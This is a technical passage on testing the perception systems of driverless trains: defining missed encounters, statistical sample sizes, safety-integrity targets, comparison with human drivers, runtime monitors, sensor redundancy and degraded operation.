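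Altered images also suit comparisons between software versions, because the tester can run the same 10,000 images after every update. This works only if the developers do not train on images from the same generator, since the network could learn the generator's artefacts. Michaelis and colleagues set a similar rule for their benchmark, reserving the 15 filters for the final test and providing four others for development.

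A good result is much weaker evidence, because the generator produces only the effects that its makers or its training images included. A detector that finds every person in 10,000 synthetic wet nights may never have been tested on a lamp reflected along a rail. More images from the same generator will lack the same effects. To state a miss rate for wet nights, an operator needs recordings of real ones.

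## Deciding whether the test results are good enough

An operator can't state a miss rate for wet nights until someone has defined a miss. A detector that first finds a person 300 m ahead may score well on images, but a train at 100 km/h needs about 610 m to stop, so it would still hit that person.

### Counting encounters instead of boxes

An *encounter* is one approach to one obstacle under one combination of conditions, such as a person on a level crossing on an unlit, rainy night. The system passes if it raises a lasting alarm while the obstacle is still at least the stopping distance away; otherwise, the encounter counts as a miss. The tester estimates the probability of a miss per encounter separately for each combination of obstacle type, speed and conditions. CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains* points out that many variables affect a safe stopping distance,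 so the calculation should assume the worst braking that the ODD permits, such as on wet rails on a downhill stretch.

The share of frames with a correct detection does not determine this probability. A camera that records ten frames a second takes about 68 frames while a train at 100 km/h moves from 800 m to 610 m from a person. A detector that finds people in half of these frames may detect every person in every second frame and miss no encounters. It may also detect half of the people in all their frames and never detect the others, and so miss half of the encounters.

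Late detection still reduces harm. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, considers a train approaching a stranded car at 130 km/h. Braking at 1 m/s², the train needs 652 m to stop. On his assumptions, it would hit the car at about 37 km/h if it began braking 600 m away, and at 88 km/h from 350 m. He cites a German standard that treats a crash above 40 km/h as fatal for the car's driver. Testers should therefore record the distance at which lasting detection begins, as well as whether the system detects the obstacle.

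Tagiew proposes plotting the distance at which a system has detected a chosen percentage of obstacles against its needless alarms per hour. An operator can set the percentage at 99 and compare that distance directly with the train's stopping distance. If the system has detected 99% of obstacles by 610 m, then on a train at 100 km/h it would fail to detect the obstacle in time to stop in 1% of encounters. His example curves are hypothetical, so they don't show what any real system achieves.

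### How an average hides a fatal weakness

The next table compares two imaginary detectors on 1,000 images, each showing one person.

| | Average IoU by day (950 images) | Average IoU at night (50 images) | Average IoU over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Detector B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Detector B is much safer than Detector A, which has the better overall average but finds nobody at night. Detector A's boxes fit more tightly by day, but this matters little because the train will brake for anything on the rails.

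Averaging over classes can have the same effect. RAIL-BENCH has seven classes, so if a detector's AP for people fell from 60 to 0, its mAP would drop by only 8.6 points. A 10-point gain in each of the other six classes would cancel the loss.

Tagiew adds that IoU ignores the direction of an error. A box displaced sideways can make a person on the track appear to be beside it, while an equal displacement in another direction may do no harm. He also objects that mAP scores single images, whereas a train receives a sequence as it approaches.

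The results table should therefore have a row for every condition combination, with the number of encounters, the number of misses and the statistical upper limit on the miss rate. Thomas and Conrad (2025) describe a similar division in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, where developers can split an ODD into very small parts, called micro-ODDs, and verify the model in each one. If a manager insists on a single number, it should come from the worst row.

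### The cost of needless braking

A miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a system that brakes all the time never misses an obstacle. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals, along with recognising obstacles and people. *Development of a methodology for defining an acceptable level of risk*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Niš, also requires that obstacle detection not make the railway less efficient or economical.

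Tagiew explains that many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have stopped, and that such stops delay other traffic and can damage vehicles. Standing passengers may also fall, and a long halt may tempt some to climb out onto the next track.

Because nearly every frame shows a clear line, even a tiny error rate per frame causes many needless stops. At ten frames a second, a system processes 36,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 100,000 wrongly triggers the brakes, that is a needless stop every 2.8 hours. The branch line runs 40 trains a day for 45 minutes each, or 30 train-hours, so it would have about 11 needless stops a day. Limiting them to one a month would require an error rate of about one frame in 32 million.

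Developers can require that an obstacle appear in several frames before the train brakes. This removes random flicker but delays braking slightly, and it doesn't help with a post that looks like a person on every run. A train could also sound its horn and brake gently first, then use the emergency brake if the detection persists.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one per 900 train-hours, the system must run for about 2,700 train-hours of ordinary service without a false alarm, which would take 90 days on the branch line. The detector must keep the same settings as in the miss tests. Otherwise a supplier could report few misses from a sensitive setting and few false alarms from an insensitive one.

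### How many encounters a test needs

If the true miss probability is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 299, this chance is just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 encounters without a miss can therefore claim a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 encounters without a miss.

A test plan can allow for some misses if it includes more encounters. Supporting the 1% claim takes 473 encounters if one miss is allowed, or 628 if two are allowed.

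The detector has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% target but gets through 299 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. One with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. A larger test that permits a few misses is more likely to pass a good detector, though it costs more.

Few published tests come close to these numbers. Ristić-Durrant and colleagues found in 2021 that most publications on railway obstacle detection described tests of limited scope, some using only images from the internet.

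### Correcting for related frames

Frames from one encounter are not independent, because a person in a dark coat who is hard to find in one frame is usually hard to find in the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames in each sequence, and ρ is the correlation between results within a sequence. The frames count as n separate samples when ρ = 0 and as one sample per sequence when ρ = 1.

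For 100 sequences of 30 frames with ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size is 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.8), or about 124. If the detector found the person in all 3,000 frames, the tester could claim only a miss rate below 2.4%, rather than the 0.1% they would get by ignoring the correlation.

That figure is still a miss rate per frame. For misses per encounter, the sample is the 100 sequences, which support a rate below 3.0%. That limit is too low if sequences were filmed on the same night and their results are correlated. If the crew filmed 25 sequences on each of four nights, and the correlation within a night is 0.2, the effective number of sequences is 100 / (1 + 24 × 0.2), or about 17, and the limit rises to 16%. Ten more nights of filming would therefore give the tester far more information than ten more runs on the same night.

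The correction is approximate, particularly when there are no misses. The tester also cannot estimate ρ from a test in which every result is the same, and has to use earlier tests that included misses.

### What testing alone can establish

The branch line's list has 50 condition combinations, and each needs its own sample.

| Claim for every condition | Encounters per condition | Encounters for 50 conditions | Nights or days at 20 encounters each |
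|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 14,950 | 748 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 | 7,488 |

These totals cover one kind of obstacle. They assume that encounters on the same day are independent and that the required weather occurs when it is needed. A crew working every day of the year would need more than 20 years to complete the testing in the second row.

Testing detection of cars in addition to people doubles the work. Tagiew estimates that collisions with a person make up roughly 70% of fatal accident scenarios and collisions with a car another 24%, so these two obstacles come first in testing. Rosić, Stamenkovic and colleagues combined accident statistics with a survey of Serbian train drivers to judge how much each kind of obstacle matters in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*. An operator could do the same for its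 own line.

The 95% confidence also applies to each condition separately. If the true miss rate were 1% in all 50 conditions, an average of two or three would pass by luck. To have 95% confidence in all 50 claims together, the tester needs 688 encounters without a miss in each condition, or 34,400 in total.

A railway can realistically show that the miss rate is at most about 1% in a few important conditions, and can show a weaker limit in many others. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) combines statistical tests with a model of redundant channels, because plain sampling would need too many images to establish very small error probabilities. The result depends on showing that the channels fail independently.

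### The dispute over the target

The EU regulation on common safety methods offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already proven in use, or estimate the risk explicitly (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*). Thomas and Conrad find no general code for safety-critical machine learning and consider metros too sheltered for a full comparison. That leaves a comparison with a human driver or a calculated limit.

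Calculated limits often use a safety integrity level (SIL). In railway standards, SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and SIL 3 up to 10⁻⁷, or one per ten million hours. The published figures for perception are hard to reconcile.

| Origin | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gleirscher and colleagues | 10⁻⁷ per hour | Reports of "no obstacle" when one is present, for freight trains at up to 120 km/h |
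| Braband and colleagues, as Thomas and Conrad report | SIL 1, up to SIL 3 in exceptional cases | Failures of selected automated driving functions |
| safe.trAIn, as Thomas and Conrad report | 1% | Failures per demand |
| A simple assumption about drivers, as Thomas and Conrad report | 10⁻³ per hour | Human errors |

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. A failure rate per hour depends on how often the train meets an obstacle, while the probability of failure per demand does not. If an obstacle appears once in 10,000 train-hours and the system misses 1% of obstacles, dangerous misses occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The calculations in the next table work backwards from a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

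| One obstacle per | Highest permitted miss rate | Encounters without a miss to support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 train-hours | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 train-hours | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100,000 train-hours | 1% | 299 |

safe.trAIn's 1% is therefore equivalent to Gleirscher and colleagues' limit only if obstacles are very rare. Accident data suggest that they may not be. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, list 921 accidents in one European region over about two years. With their estimates of 700 trips a day and 1.5 hours a trip, this is one accident per 870 train-hours or so. But the list includes wild animals, trees and thrown stones. Leaving out everything that cannot harm a person or derail a train might reduce the rate a hundredfold, and the permitted miss rate would rise by the same factor. The definition of an obstacle therefore matters as much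 as the choice of SIL.

The analysts also make different assumptions about severity. Gleirscher and colleagues justify 10⁻⁷ partly because a freight train carries few people, a reason that doesn't apply to the branch line's passenger trains. They report that ATO-RISK, a project for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, also concluded that SIL 3 was the strictest level needed and described circumstances in which a less strict level might be enough. ATO-RISK sorted accidents into severity classes because German data were too sparse to estimate every parameter. Tagiew instead cites separate limits of 10⁻⁷ per hour for accidents with one death and 10⁻⁹ per hour for those with more.

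Another possible target is that the whole railway should be at least as safe as it is now. This allows trade-offs, since an automated train might detect obstacles slightly later than a driver but never pass a signal through inattention. But the existing safeguards may rely on a driver. In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste and Viacava (2025) had to reassess such safeguards because they had been designed for manually operated trains. Their analysis sets safety levels for other parts of the automation but leaves perception to a separate work package, so it does not provide a target number for perception either.

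### How well human drivers do

Perhaps the simplest target is to perform as well as a human driver. Tagiew and Balaji argue that the law permits this because cameras and eyes receive similar input, but the regulation also requires similar operational and environmental conditions. The system therefore has to match a driver in the dark and in fog, as well as on average.

Detection distances have been collected from several countries. The median detection distances for a person given earlier, 240 m by day and less than 60 m at night, come from German field trials. In the other figures, detection distance varies strongly with contrast and size.

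| Object | Distance at detection |
|---|---|
| 2 m² rectangle, 8% contrast, day | 500 m (median) |
| 0.4 m² rectangle, 8% contrast, day | 240 m (median) |
| 2 m² rectangle, 30% contrast, night | 180 m (median) |
| 0.4 m² rectangle, 30% contrast, night | 60 m (median) |
| Person in a safety jacket, day | 400 m (median) |
| Person in a safety jacket, night | Under 60 m (median) |
| Adult-sized target, good visibility | 323 m (mean), from 147 to 600 m |
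| Child-sized target, good visibility | 186 m (mean), from 106 to 320 m |

None of these measurements covers fog or rain, so the human target for those conditions is still missing.

Tagiew and Balaji also publish 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes appeared about 800 m ahead on straight track, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The drivers knew to expect cubes, whereas a driver on a quiet line may go years without meeting an obstacle, so their reaction times are probably shorter than they would be in service. The dataset also omits how many cubes the drivers missed completely, which is needed to set a miss-rate target. In *Train Driver Visual Performance*, Cogan and Milius use a survival model for the reaction times of 18 drivers. Such models can include trials that end without a reaction, so they can account for missed obstacles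 if those trials were recorded.

Lahneche and colleagues estimate that drivers in service avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with a 95% interval of 16–40%, and about 12% in all conditions. Because railways rarely record near misses, the researchers assume that drivers avoid no collisions at night or on curves, so the accident rate there equals the obstacle rate. They then attribute the lower accident rate on straight track by day to drivers avoiding collisions.

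The assumption could make the estimate of drivers' performance too low or too high. It counts any curve with a radius of up to 10 km as poor visibility, but a driver on open ground may see far enough to stop, so drivers could be better than the estimate. They could also be worse, because wild animals are among the most frequent obstacles in the data and many are active at night. If obstacles were 40% more common at night and on curves than on straight track by day, the same figures would mean that drivers prevent no collisions. The assumptions also imply that the accident rate relative to traffic is the same in all the poor-visibility groups, but it is 17% higher on curves at night than on curves by day. The data cover 611 usable accidents. Four of the six authors work for Futurail, which develops driverless-train software and would benefit from an attainable target.

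A detector should miss far fewer than 72% of staged encounters, so 28% is not the detection rate to require. In real encounters, many people step in front of a train when it is already too close to stop, and even a train with a perfect detector would hit them. A staged encounter gives the system time to react.

At night, the target of matching a human driver becomes very easy to meet. A train that detects a person 60 m ahead can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 28 km/h or less. On an unlit line, a train travelling at 100 km/h with a system that only matched this detection distance would usually hit the person, as it would with a human driver today. Supporters of the target can fairly reply that automation would leave the risk unchanged and that a stricter rule could delay its benefits. But the same software fault can occur on every train in the fleet, and accepting human limits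 at night gives suppliers little reason to add a sensor that works in the dark.

A reasonable compromise is to require the system to at least match drivers in every condition and to meet a calculated limit for the whole service. The comparison with drivers is practical because large differences take few tests to detect. If drivers miss 30% of staged people at a given distance and the system misses 10%, about 100 encounters for each are enough to show that the system is better.

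### From results to a decision

The tester, operator and assessor should agree on the following before the test begins:

- the obstacles, speeds and condition combinations
- the required detection distance
- the highest acceptable miss and false-alarm rates, with the confidence level
- the number of encounters and misses allowed
- the reasons for declaring a run invalid

Suppose they require a miss rate below 1% for people at 610 m, at 95% confidence. The results below are invented.

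| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Upper limit on miss rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, open line | 628 | 2 | 1.0% | Accept |
| Unlit dry night, level crossing | 299 | 9 | 5.2% | Retrain or add a sensor |
| Mist, visibility 1,000–2,000 m | 299 | 60 | 24% | Cut speed |
| Twilight, lying snow, town | 40 | 0 | 7.2% | Exclude until tested further |

The snow row has no misses, but 40 encounters are too few to accept it. If the report gave only the observed miss rate, snow would look like the best of the four.

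To choose between retraining and adding a sensor, a careful annotator can look in the full-resolution images for the people the model missed. If the annotator can find them, better training may help. If noise or fog hides them completely, the model has nothing to learn from, and the train needs another sensor. After retraining, the tester has to repeat the tests in the other conditions too, since those results may have become worse. If a sensor is added, the combined system must pass the same test in the same condition.

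A test encounter in which the perception system misses a person still counts as a failure, even if the train has a sensor that detects collisions. Such a sensor can limit further harm by stopping the train after a collision. *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025) calls the detection of impacts and overruns an important complement to perception.

Cutting speed to 60 km/h shortens the stopping distance to about 230 m. In fog with a visibility of 1,000 m, an object at that distance keeps about three times as much contrast as one at 600 m. If the plan named this lower speed in advance, the tester can rescore the existing recordings at 230 m. *Results of automatically stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) reports that a system based mainly on stereo cameras consistently detected people at 50–70 m in a shunting yard, by day and in good visibility. Under the braking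 assumptions used here, that range suits speeds of about 25–31 km/h, which is workable in a yard but far too slow for the branch line.

Excluding a condition from operation is the last resort, and it is practical only for rare conditions such as snowy twilight. Unlit nights are too common to exclude, so a poor result on them requires a technical solution or a lower speed. Exclusion also works only if the train can detect when the excluded condition begins.

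### How thresholds chosen afterwards mislead

If a team can raise the acceptable miss rate after seeing the results, any result can pass. For example, after nine misses in 299 encounters at the unlit crossing, the team might decide that a miss rate of 6% is acceptable after all.

Pooling results from different conditions can hide a failure. If the team adds 1,500 clear-day encounters without a miss to the original 299, which included nine misses, the upper limit on the miss rate falls to about 0.9%. The combined result passes the 1% limit although detection at the crossing has not improved. Scoring detections at 400 m instead of 610 m can have the same effect, since people are larger in the image at 400 m.

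Any rule for discarding test runs must apply to detections as well as misses. After a miss, it is tempting to discard the run because someone can usually find something unusual in the video, such as an odd posture or a smear on the glass. If an odd posture makes a run invalid, runs in which the system detected an oddly posed person must be discarded too. A smear on the glass is a normal part of service, so it is not a reason to discard a run.

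Repeated attempts also weaken the confidence level. If a supplier tests ten versions, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on 299 new encounters each, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes without a miss. The report should list every version tested, including those that failed. If the team has a good reason to change a limit after seeing the results, it can write down the new limit and then test the system against it on new encounters.

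## Recognising unfamiliar conditions in service and responding to them

A driverless train has to recognise excluded conditions, such as snowy twilight, and also conditions that no test covered. Some untested conditions depend on factors that nobody listed, and others are too rare to appear reliably in test runs. A condition that makes up 0.01% of operating hours occurs for about 40 minutes a year on the branch line, so a year of test runs could easily miss it, but a fleet serving 100 such lines would meet it for about 70 hours a year.

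Developers therefore add *runtime monitoring*, which the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes as continuously checking a network's behaviour and outputs while it operates. A train can also check its surroundings and the camera images before the network processes them.

### Measuring the surroundings

The simplest monitor compares the sun's position, the rainfall and the visibility with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD).

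The camera can also measure visibility along the track, which a sensor on the train's roof can't. Suppose a mast 600 m ahead has a contrast of 80% against the sky on a clear day and 14% today. By Koschmieder's law, the visibility is about 3 × 600 / ln(80/14), or roughly 1,000 m. This works only by day and for masts that stand out against the sky.

To avoid repeated braking in drifting fog, the train could slow down as soon as visibility falls below 1,000 m and speed up only after visibility has stayed above 1,200 m for several minutes.

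These measurements are easy to explain and to test, but they cover only the factors in the ODD. They also can't reveal a smear on the camera's pane.

### Checking the image

A program can measure the number of saturated pixels, the sharpness of edges and the amount of noise in an image, then compare these with the values for normal images. Ferreira and colleagues report that such methods detect sensor defects, water droplets and changes in light or weather well, but not subtle changes such as an unfamiliar class of object.

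The sharpness check should concentrate on the small part of the image that shows the distant track, because sharp ballast near the train can keep the average sharpness high while everything at 600 m is blurred. To find dirt, the program can average a thousand frames from a moving train. The scenery blends into a smooth grey, while a dirty patch stays in place.

An *autoencoder* is a more flexible alternative. This network compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on normal images, it rebuilds unusual ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image triggers an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues warn that the autoencoder and the detector may learn different features even when trained on the same images. The alarm may then go off for images the detector handles well, or stay silent for images it handles badly.

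### Measuring distance in feature space

Out-of-distribution detection looks for images unlike the training data by comparing features, the numbers that a network computes from an image. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, take these features from vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on very varied images. Their simplest methods include *mean feature similarity*:

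1. The foundation model turns each of the detector's n training images into a list of numbers, the feature vector f_i.
2. The developer averages these vectors to get f̄ = (f_1 + … + f_n)/n.
3. In service, the model computes the vector f* of each new image.
4. The monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, c = (f* · f̄) / (|f*| |f̄|). A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction.
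5. If c falls below a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The developer sets the threshold on images kept out of step 2, for example so that 95% of normal images pass.

Real feature vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If three training images have the vectors (5, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 0), their mean is (4, 1). A new image with the vector (3, 1) has a similarity to the mean of 13 / (√10 · √17), or 0.997. One with the vector (1, 3) has a similarity of 7 / (√10 · √17), or 0.54. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would accept the first new image and flag the second.

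The mean is a poor summary if the training data fall into separate groups. Suppose all day images have the vector (1, 0) and all night images (0, 1), in equal numbers. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and every training image has a similarity to it of only 0.71. An image at (1, 1), which resembles neither group, has a similarity of 1 and passes as familiar. Two other methods in the benchmark avoid this problem. A *Gaussian mixture* describes the training features as several overlapping clusters, and a *normalising flow* learns a reversible transformation that turns their distribution into a simple bell-shaped one. Both estimate how often features like the new image's occur in the training data.

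### What the benchmark found

Keser and colleagues compared four foundation models and five ways of modelling the features on road images. Most of their tests used Cityscapes as the normal data. A version of Grounding DINO combined with a normalising flow performed best overall. The table gives the share of shifted images that passed as normal when the threshold accepted 95% of normal images, so lower is better.

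| Shift | Gaussian mixture | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards lying on the road | 32% | 16% |
| Objects inserted by a generative model | 58% | 2% |
| Light artificial fog | 79% | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | 17% | 0% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 0% |
| Real rain | 60% | 35% |
| Real snow | 24% | 4% |

The flow let through at most 8% of the images of real fog and real night. Mean feature similarity did much worse with the same foundation model, letting through 52% of the images with real road hazards and 82% of those with inserted objects. With another model, CLIP, the simpler method did better on real hazards, letting through 27% of the images compared with 37% for the flow.

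The light-fog result is worrying for railways because even this fog is thicker than the branch line's ODD allows. The monitor would probably miss thinner mist more often, since most of the image looks normal while a person at the stopping distance has almost no contrast. Small, distant objects cause a similar problem. A person at 600 m covers about 56 of the two million pixels in a frame, too few to have much effect on a feature vector that describes the whole image. Running the monitor on an enlarged crop of the distant track might help, but the benchmark did not test this.

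In the benchmark, unfamiliarity was also only loosely linked to errors. The best monitor flagged almost every image in a collection of Indian street scenes. When Keser and colleagues ran a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes on the same collection, its mean IoU was 43.6 on all the images and 49.4 on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. Rejecting the other three-quarters therefore raised mean IoU by less than six points.

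### Testing a monitor

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that testers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches, not by how well it recognises unusual images. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 staged encounters take place in snow. The detector misses 10 people in the snow and 30 in the other encounters, mostly people in dark coats. The monitor raises an alarm in every snow encounter and in no other, so it recognises snow perfectly but catches only 10 of the 40 misses.

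This monitor recognises snow perfectly, but it catches only 10 of the detector's 40 misses and slows the train in 190 encounters in which the detector worked. A tester should report all three results. Recognising snow still matters if the ODD excludes it, so the monitor may need separate tests for recognising when the train has left the ODD and for catching detector errors.

False alarms need a separate test during ordinary service. If 5% of normal frames trigger an alarm, a camera recording ten frames a second produces 1,800 false alarms an hour. As with false obstacles, the train could wait for repeated alarms before responding, say in 20 of the last 30 frames, but an unusual bridge may still trigger alarms in 30 frames in a row.

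Waiting for 20 frames also takes two seconds, during which a train at 100 km/h travels 56 m. Testers should use video that includes the change in conditions and measure the delay from that change to the train's response, including the monitor's computing time.

Published results cannot safely replace such tests. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which several monitoring methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers. They also describe tests that run the same simulated drive with and without the monitor to measure how many dangerous events it prevents and how often it stops the vehicle needlessly.

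### Thermal cameras, LiDAR and radar

A monitor can detect that the camera is no longer reliable, but only another sensor can supply the missing information. The table lists where each sensor helps a camera.

| Sensor | Where it helps | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | People and animals in darkness, some fog | Dense fog, a background as warm as the body, objects as cold as their surroundings |
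| LiDAR | Darkness, measuring distance and shape | Fog, rain, falling snow, dark surfaces far away |
| Radar | Darkness, fog, dust | Heavy rain, echoes from other objects, obstacles close together |

A thermal camera records heat radiation, so it needs no headlamp. However, it can miss objects that are the same temperature as their surroundings. On a hot afternoon, the ballast may be as warm as a person's skin, and a rock that has lain on the track all night is as cold as the ballast around it.

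Droplets and snowflakes scatter LiDAR's laser light, which weakens the echo from a real object and adds false points. Yan and Bengtsson explain that a filter can remove isolated points, such as drifting snowflakes, but the false points from rain and fog are often too densely packed for it to remove. Other filters delete weak echoes, which is risky on a railway because a dark coat several hundred metres away also returns a weak echo.

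Fog hardly scatters radar waves because they are much longer than a fog droplet is wide. However, *ObsDriveBench* (2026) points out that radar gives only coarse geometry. A beam one degree wide covers about 10 m at a distance of 600 m, enough to include the neighbouring track. Yan and Bengtsson write that radar may also miss small objects, even children. Radar can use an object's speed to distinguish it from its surroundings, but this does not help with a car stalled on a level crossing.

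Evidence that radar works in rain comes mostly from shorter distances. Raindrops can be about as large as the wavelength of millimetre-wave radar, and Yan and Bengtsson cite measurements in which rain affected radar more than any other weather. If heavy rain weakens the signal by 10 decibels per kilometre, the echo from an object 100 m away loses about a third of its strength, and the echo from 600 m away loses about 94%. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds simulated weather to camera and LiDAR data but leaves the radar data unchanged, because no validated model of radar degradation exists. Good results for radar in that benchmark therefore partly reflect the assumption that weather does not degrade radar data.

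Yan and Bengtsson warn that if one network combines the raw data from all the sensors, a degraded sensor can harm the whole result. Using a separate detector for each sensor avoids this and lets the train brake when any detector finds an obstacle. This reduces missed obstacles, but the false alarms of all the detectors add up.

### Gleirscher's three modules and a voter

Gleirscher and colleagues try to reach the required safety with cameras alone. Their design is for GoA4 freight trains running at up to 120 km/h.

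Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel finds one, and if they report different distances, it uses the shorter one. If the channels disagree for long, it also reports a fault. The complete system has three such modules with different software and training, and a second voter brakes the train unless all three report that the line is clear. The train therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or a voter fails.

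The risk estimate uses these assumptions:

- each channel misses 4% of obstacles, although published results suggest that rates below 2% are not yet achievable
- the train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice in 24 hours
- the channels and modules miss obstacles independently of one another
- the cameras recognise disabling weather themselves, and the train then makes an emergency stop

Both channels of a module miss an obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Gleirscher and colleagues put the hazard rate of a single module at about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but their own inputs give 2/24 × 0.0016, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Both figures are far above the limit of 10⁻⁷, so the error does not affect the case for using three modules. For those, the rate is

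2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times below the limit. They conclude that such a system could already be certified.

They also propose a test for kinds of obstacle that the network overlooks. The tester groups images that the network recognises as obstacles in the same way, then draws random obstacle images from a large database until every group has appeared. A further calculation gives the number of draws needed to find an overlooked group of a given frequency. The method is limited by its database, because if the database contains no obstacles in mist at 600 m, no number of draws will show that the network misses them.

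The estimate does not include needless stops. If each of the six channels reported a false obstacle once in 1,000 hours, the train would stop needlessly about once every 167 hours. That rate is more than five times the branch line's limit of one needless stop in 900 train-hours.

### When channels fail together

This estimate depends on the channels' misses being independent. Suppose two channels each miss 1% of people. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01% of encounters. But if 10% of each channel's misses have a shared cause, that cause alone makes both fail in 0.1% of encounters. The remaining misses coincide by chance in about another 0.008% (0.9% × 0.9%), so the joint rate is about 0.11%, or 11 times the rate with independent misses.

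The effect on six channels is much greater. In the next table, some of the misses affect all six channels at once, and the other assumptions are those of Gleirscher and colleagues.

| Share of misses common to all six channels | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.003% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The system stays within the limit only if no more than about one miss in 33,000 is common to all the channels. Assuming two obstacles or degraded scenes a day may be pessimistic, but even with one every 1,000 hours, the rate of common misses would be 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour if they made up 10% of all misses, which is 40 times the limit. Adding a fourth camera module would hardly help, because the shared cause would make it miss too.

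Weather is such a cause, even if the channels share no fault. Suppose 2% of encounters take place in fog, and each channel misses 40% of people in fog and 0.2% in clear air. Each channel then misses about 1% of people overall. Even if the two channels fail independently in fog, both miss the person there in 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32% of all encounters. This is 32 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all encounters.

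Gleirscher and colleagues recognise weather as an unavoidable *common-cause failure*, one event that disables several channels at once. They expect at least one channel of a module to detect it, because consecutive images in fog look identical and shapeless, while snow looks like white noise. This check may work in dense fog, but at a visibility of 1,000 m, nearby masts are still sharp and move through the image. The check would then fail to detect the fog, even though a person in a dark coat at 600 m has a contrast of only about 3%.

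Their test for independence identifies the pixels that each channel relied on and checks statistically whether the two sets are related. This test also has a weakness, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same person in the dark, while two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the person. A more direct test is to stage encounters with people in each condition, run both channels on them and count how often both miss the same person.

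Replacing one camera channel with radar makes fog unlikely to cause both channels to fail, but other faults still could. Ice may cover both sensors, a knock may move their common mounting, and both channels may use the same faulty map to decide where the track is. The tester should create each of these faults deliberately.

### Slowing down, stopping and remote operators

If the detection range falls, the train can match its speed to the distance that it can still monitor. Setting the stopping distance equal to a detection range D and solving for the speed gives

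v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aD)

With D = 200 m, t = 2 s and a = 0.7 m/s², the highest safe speed is 15.4 m/s, or about 55 km/h. If damp rails reduce the braking deceleration to 0.4 m/s², the limit falls to 43 km/h. Running for ten kilometres at 55 km/h instead of 100 km/h adds about five minutes to a journey.

Yan and Bengtsson likewise suggest a degraded mode with reduced speed when the weather is too poor for obstacle detection. However, the train can't reach the lower speed at once. If it enters a fog bank at 100 km/h and the range drops to 200 m, it needs about 440 m and 20 seconds to slow to 55 km/h, including the reaction time. For most of that distance, it could not stop before reaching an obstacle that had just come into view. A warning from the train ahead or from a trackside sensor is therefore more useful than a fast alarm on board.

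A train that completely loses perception should stop, but where it stops matters. A train that stops in a tunnel is harder to evacuate, and one that stops on a level crossing blocks the road. If the sensors fail just before such a place and the last reliable images showed a clear track, continuing slowly may be safer, provided the train can still stop within the part of the track it has checked. According to Mediafax's *Tren fără mecanic, testat cu succes în Germania*, the AutomatedTrain's on-board controller keeps in contact with the control centre and should bring the train to a safe state after a fault.

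A remote operator can then decide whether the train may continue. Libertatea's *Mecanicul era la 20 de kilometri distanță* describes a demonstration near Berlin in which a driver 20 km away controlled an S-Bahn train over 5G, with reserve drivers in the cab. Regulation and network stability were the main obstacles to wider use, and depots were the likely first application. Semana's *Prueban la conducción remota 5G en Alemania* reports that video delays in a Munich trial were below 50 milliseconds, the time a train at 100 km/h takes to travel 1.4 m.

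The time an operator needs to understand the scene matters far more. If this takes 20 seconds, a train at 100 km/h travels 556 m in that time, so it should slow down or stop before the operator takes over. The operator also sees the same foggy images that the software failed to interpret. People may be better than the software at recognising an odd object, such as a tarpaulin on the rails, but they can't see a person the camera did not record.

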